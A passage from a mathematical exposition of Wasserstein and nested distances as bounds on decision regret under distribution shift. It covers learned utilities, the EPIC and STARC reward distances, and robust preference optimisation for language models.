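The proof uses the best policy for P and a coupling that does not look ahead. Someone who faces Q observes Y one step at a time. At each step, they draw the next part of an imaginary sequence X from the coupling, given what they have seen and drawn so far, and take the action that the policy would take for X. They can draw X this way because the coupling needs no information about the future of Y. Their expected utility is lower than the policy's under P by at most L times the expected distance between X and Y. A randomized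 policy can't do better than the best policy for Q, so the best value under Q is at least the best value under P minus L times the nested distance. Exchanging P and Q gives the bound in the other direction.

*Adapted Wasserstein Distances and Stability in Mathematical Finance* proves related bounds for hedging, which means trading to offset the risk of a financial contract.

The theorem compares the best values, so it does not guarantee that an unchanged policy still works. Suppose the signal drifts down by 2δ, so that −3δ now precedes −1 and −δ precedes 1. The nested distance is only 2δ, and the best policy still earns 1. But somebody who keeps betting on the sign of the signal now always bets on −1 and earns 0 on average. To earn 1 again, they would have to move their threshold from 0 to −2δ. The proof shows how to adapt the policy with a regret of at most 2L times the nested distance,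 but this requires knowing how the old signals correspond to the new ones.

### The cost of estimating it

The empirical distribution of a sample can stay far from the true distribution in nested distance, however large the sample is. Suppose the signal is uniform between 0 and 1, and the outcome is a fair coin toss, worth 1 or −1, that is independent of the signal. In a sample of n records, all the signals are different, so each appears with only one outcome. The signal therefore determines the outcome exactly in the empirical distribution, and a planner who treats this distribution as the true one would expect to win every bet. For each signal in the sample, the inner W1 distance between the observed outcome and a fair coin toss is 1. The nested distance between the empirical and true distributions is therefore at least 1 for every n, even though the ordinary W1 distance goes to zero as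 n grows.

Grouping similar signals solves this. If we divide the signals into m equal intervals and replace each signal with the middle of its interval, we move the signals by about 1/(4m) on average. Each interval then has about n/m records, so the estimated distribution of its outcomes has a typical error of √(m/n). Narrower intervals reduce the first error but increase the second. The best m grows like n^(1/3), and the total error shrinks like n^(−1/3). It is about 0.1 for 1,000 records and 0.01 for a million.

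The number of groups grows exponentially with the length of the history. If a decision can depend on two measurements from each of the last three days, each divided into ten intervals, there are a million possible histories. Computing the distance also takes a lot of computation. Two scenario trees with ten branches at every step have 10,000 nodes each after four steps, which makes 100 million pairs of nodes, each with its own transport problem.

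Both requirements are much lower if the future depends only on a current state with few coordinates, because the clinic can then group records by state instead of by history. If tomorrow's backlog depends on the past only through today's backlog, dividing today's backlog into ten intervals gives ten groups, however many days the clinic plans ahead.

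## When the utility function is itself learned

A clinic may have to use its patients' ratings or choices to learn what they want. It fits an estimate û of the true utility u to the outcomes of past decisions, then uses û to make new decisions. If these lead to different outcomes, û may be much less accurate for those outcomes.

### A bound in two parts

Let û and u have Lipschitz constants L_û and L_u. Their difference û − u then changes by at most L_û + L_u per unit of distance, and taking its absolute value doesn't make it steeper. Applying the basic bound to |û − u| gives

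E_Q|û − u| ≤ E_P|û − u| + (L_û + L_u)·W1(P, Q).

The first term is the average error under the distribution P that the clinic learned from. If this error is 0.1, both constants are 2 and the shift is 1, the error under Q is at most 0.1 + (2 + 2)·1 = 4.1. The error reaches this bound if, for example, the outcome is always 0 under P and always 1 under Q, with û(x) = 2x + 0.1 and u(x) = −2x. The error is then 0.1 under P and 4.1 under Q.

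If the clinic chooses the action with the highest expected û, its regret is at most the error of û on the outcomes of the chosen action plus the error on the outcomes of the best action. The second error matters even if the clinic has never tried the best action.

### Why optimisation enlarges the shift

Suppose consultations at a clinic last 10 or 12 minutes, equally often, and patients' ratings rise by 1 per minute. The clinic learns û(x) = x, where x is the length in minutes. This equals the true utility at both observed lengths, but beyond 12 minutes the true utility falls by 1 per minute, because patients have other things to do.

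A clinic that maximises û makes consultations as long as it can, say 30 minutes. This moves the distribution by 19 minutes in W1. The predicted utility is 30 and the true utility is −6, so the error is 36, close to the bound of 2·19 = 38. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) note in *STARC* that optimising a learned reward always shifts the distribution, so accuracy on a test set is not enough. Optimisation also favours overestimates, because between two outcomes of equal true utility it picks the one that û overrates.

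The clinic can calculate L_û, at least in principle, because it has the function û. It can't calculate L_u, because the steepest slope between observed outcomes gives only a lower bound. Here that bound is 1, but the ratings would be the same if true utility fell by 10 per minute after 12 minutes. Any value for L_u is therefore an assumption about patients that data from P alone cannot confirm. A few ratings of 20-minute consultations would have revealed the problem in this example.

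In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) show how badly a policy can perform when its training reward is wrong in one rarely visited place. In their simulated task, a point has to move around a wall to reach a goal. They built a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Random movement rarely reaches that spot, and an expert almost never does. Policies trained on Mirage had an average true return of −30.4, against −5.2 for policies trained on the true reward.

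Mirage was deliberately designed as a trap, but two rewards learned from demonstrations had a similar weakness. The policies trained alongside these rewards had true returns of −5.4 and −5.1, while new policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards had returns of −27.3 and −30.7.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Some differences between rewards have no effect on decisions. Examples are multiplying the reward by a positive number and potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, for some bounded function Φ. Over a whole sequence, the added terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, which no policy can change.

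Gleave and colleagues' distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), is unaffected by both. It first removes the shaping, then takes the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which lies between 0 and 1.

With finitely many states and actions, a small EPIC distance limits regret. Take the best policy for each of the two rewards, and suppose that at every time step, no transition is more than K times as likely under these policies as under the coverage distribution. The regret from optimising the wrong reward is then at most

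16·K·‖R‖·EPIC/(1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ is the root mean square of the true reward R over the coverage distribution.

In continuous spaces there may be no finite K. If a robot follows one exact path, the set of points it visits has probability zero under any spread-out coverage distribution. Two rewards could differ by any amount on that path and still have an EPIC distance of zero, so agreement on the coverage distribution does not bound regret. If both rewards are Lipschitz, a large difference on the path must extend to a surrounding region with positive probability, where it can affect the EPIC distance.

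To use this, Gleave and colleagues relax the Wasserstein distance. Let μ be the distribution of transitions under a policy and ν the coverage distribution. An ordinary coupling has to move μ onto exactly ν. The relaxed distance W_α(μ, ν) lets each place receive up to α times its probability under ν. For any f with Lipschitz constant L_f,

E_μ|f| ≤ α·E_ν|f| + L_f·W_α(μ, ν).

Setting α = 1 gives the ordinary W1 bound. A larger α multiplies the error on the coverage distribution ν but reduces how far probability mass has to move. Suppose ν is uniform on [0, 1] and the policy's distribution is uniform on [0, 0.1]. If the rewards differ by 0.01 on average under ν and L_f = 4, the ordinary bound is 0.01 + 4·0.45 = 1.81. With α = 10, no mass has to move, so the bound is 10·0.01 = 0.1.

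Now let both rewards have Lipschitz constant at most L, so that their difference has constant at most 2L. Adding up the discounted errors for the two policies gives

regret ≤ 2α/(1 − γ)·(average difference under ν) + 4L·Σ γ^t·B(t),

where B(t) is the larger of the two policies' relaxed distances from ν at time t. The EPIC version of the theorem is

regret ≤ 16·‖R‖·(α·EPIC/(1 − γ) + L·Σ γ^t·B(t)).

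Gleave and colleagues define L as the Lipschitz constant of the original rewards, but it has to be the constant of the shaped and rescaled rewards, because their proof applies the previous bound to those. Otherwise, halving both rewards would halve the regret but divide the second term by four.

The second term does not shrink as the EPIC distance does. Gleave and colleagues prove separately that regret still goes to zero with the EPIC distance if the space is bounded and the coverage density is everywhere above some positive number. When there are many dimensions, however, low regret can require an extremely small EPIC distance. For example, on a ten-dimensional cube with side 1, measuring distance by the largest difference in any coordinate, two rewards with Lipschitz constant 2 can differ by 1 at some point but by only 0.00009 on average.

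The coverage distribution mattered in the experiment too. The EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.017 over random movement and 0.00005 over the expert's movement, but 0.397 over a mixture of the two. The mixture often got past the wall and then strayed from the goal, so it reached the spot where the rewards differ. All three distributions gave the same ranking of the rewards that Gleave and colleagues learned by ordinary methods. A low distance also predicted good returns in a second maze with the wall in a different place.

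### Regret as a share of what is achievable

Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC bounds the wrong kind of regret. Its bound is proportional to ‖R‖, which can be very large even when the choice of policy hardly matters. Suppose returns range from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best, but ‖R‖ is 100 because of large rewards for transitions that never happen in this environment. With γ = 0.9 and an EPIC distance of 0.001, the bound is at least 16, since K can't be below 1. This bound is uninformative, because no policy can lose more than 1.

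"STARC: A General Framework for Quantifying Differences Between Reward Functions" proposes dividing regret by the range of achievable returns, and proves that EPIC gives no bound on this ratio. It introduces a family of distances, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), that does bound it. STARC removes the effect of shaping and of any change in how the reward depends on the next state that leaves its expected value the same. It then rescales the rewards and measures the distance between them.

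For each environment there is a constant U such that, whenever the learned reward ranks one policy at least as high as another, choosing it loses at most

U·(range of achievable returns)·(STARC distance).

A lower bound of the same form, with a smaller constant, also holds for some pair of policies. A small STARC distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. EPIC has no such lower bound, and Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can have one in every environment. If actions don't affect what happens, regret is zero whatever the rewards are.

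In 49,152 comparisons of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC.

I find the objection convincing for a known environment, since a loss of 1 is serious if only 1 was at stake.

The guarantee is proved only for finite spaces, though, and depends on how the environment behaves. Computing either distance also requires the true reward, or a trusted substitute, on every transition that matters. Neither distance removes the need for an assumption about L_u.

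### Preferences between answers

Developers of language models often learn a reward from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, a person whose rewards for the answers are r₁ and r₂ chooses the first with probability

e^(r₁)/(e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)).

When people disagree, such choices may not even determine the first term of the two-part bound. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that with two people and two answers, no method can recover the average reward to within any fixed error, even from unlimited data. Someone whose rewards for the two answers differ by 10 chooses the one they prefer almost every time, as does someone whose rewards differ by 100. Nearly identical choices can therefore come from very different average rewards.

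Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model without a separate reward, using β·log(π/π_ref) as the reward instead. Here π is the probability the model gives to an answer, π_ref is the probability before this training, and β is a chosen constant. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri et al., 2025) introduces Wasserstein DPO, which minimises the worst expected loss over a Wasserstein ball around the data distribution. Each data point consists of a prompt, two answers and a label for the preferred one.

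The guarantee for the robust method assumes that the logarithm of an answer's probability is linear in known features, up to a constant for each prompt. It also requires the data to vary enough in every direction of the features, for every distribution in the ball. With n comparisons, the fitted parameters are then within order n^(−1/4) of those that unlimited data would give. For ordinary DPO the order is n^(−1/2). Halving the error therefore takes sixteen times as much data with the robust method, compared with four times for ordinary DPO.

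The proof has a gap because it applies Hoeffding's inequality, which here requires parameters fixed in advance, to parameters fitted to the sample. Closing the gap requires a bound that holds for all parameters at once, and such a bound would normally depend on the number of features. The guarantee also does not ensure that the ball contains the population that will use the model.

Computing the worst case exactly is too hard for a large model, so Xu and colleagues add a penalty to the ordinary loss:

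ρ·√(average squared size of the loss gradient with respect to the data point).

This approximation comes from a theorem about W2, not W1, for a radius ρ of order 1/√n. A radius that small covers sampling error but not a real change in preferences.

In a first experiment, they trained GPT-2 on preferences that mainly favoured text expressing fear, then shifted the test preferences towards anger. Ordinary DPO did best when the test preferences were close to the training ones and got much worse as they moved away, while the robust versions stayed stable. In a second experiment, they trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of objectives such as truthfulness and complexity. The robust versions did better on all five test objectives, three of which were not used in training. Reward models supplied the preferences in both experiments, so neither tested a shift between groups of people.

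A third experiment evaluated Llama models with one and three billion parameters on standard tests of ability. The table gives the results, including scores for a version of the method that uses a Kullback–Leibler ball.

| Test | 1B, ordinary | 1B, Wasserstein | 3B, ordinary | 3B, Wasserstein | 3B, Kullback–Leibler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
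| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Multistep reasoning (MUSR) | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

The Wasserstein version improved instruction following, but no other score changed by more than 0.02. Xu and colleagues ran only the Kullback–Leibler version on a model with eight billion parameters, because the Wasserstein penalty requires a second gradient calculation. These tests mostly have fixed right answers, so they are weak evidence about changing preferences.

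### Which texts are close?

Defining a Wasserstein ball of texts requires a distance between texts, called the ground metric. A common choice is the distance between their embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to them. Zhu and colleagues list a badly specified ground metric among the modelling choices that can determine whether a method succeeds or fails.

Distances between embeddings may not match differences in what people value. "Take this with alcohol" and "Do not take this with alcohol" share most of their words, so an embedding may place them close together. If they are 0.1 apart and their utilities differ by 10, L_u is at least 100, and a Wasserstein-1 shift of 0.1 can change expected utility by 10. Two versions of the same advice in different dialects may be far apart, although patients value them equally. Deriving the metric from utility would fix both problems,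 but we would need to know the utility already.

The metric must also define a distance between labels, because a new population may read the same prompts and answers but prefer different answers, which changes only the labels. If reversing a label counts as a distance of c and a tenth of the labels reverse, the distribution moves by at most 0.1·c. The choice of c therefore determines how much disagreement a Wasserstein ball of a given radius allows. The gradient penalty can account for such reversals only if it treats the label as a number that varies continuously between 0 and 1.

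Procaccia and colleagues use embeddings to handle near-duplicate answers in preference data, such as two answers that differ by a synonym. They assume every person's reward is Lipschitz in the distance between embeddings, so near-duplicates have nearly the same value to everybody. Adding a near-duplicate should then barely change the learned reward.

The standard method doesn't have this property. It fits a single Bradley–Terry model to everybody's choices, with a penalty on large rewards, which ranks answers by their average win rate against the others. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 75% prefer B to C. The average win rate is 0.6 for A and (0.4 + 0.75)/2 = 0.575 for B, so A ranks first. If a near-copy of C is added, A's average stays at 0.6 but B's rises to (0.4 + 0.75 + 0.75)/3 ≈ 0.63, so B ranks first even though nobody's preferences have changed.

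Procaccia and colleagues solve this by giving less weight to answers that resemble others. They prove that, with these weights, adding an answer changes the learned reward as little as we like if the answer is close enough to an existing one. They assume in the proof that the win rates in the data equal those in the population. In a case study where language models wrote answers to one prompt and also judged them, adding near-copies changed the standard method's rewards significantly more than the weighted method's.

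The weights help only if answers with similar embeddings also have similar values. If the two pieces of advice about alcohol count as near-duplicates, the method gives both less weight, even though people's choices between them are highly informative. An analyst can look for such cases by checking whether any answers with similar embeddings have very different win rates against the other answers.
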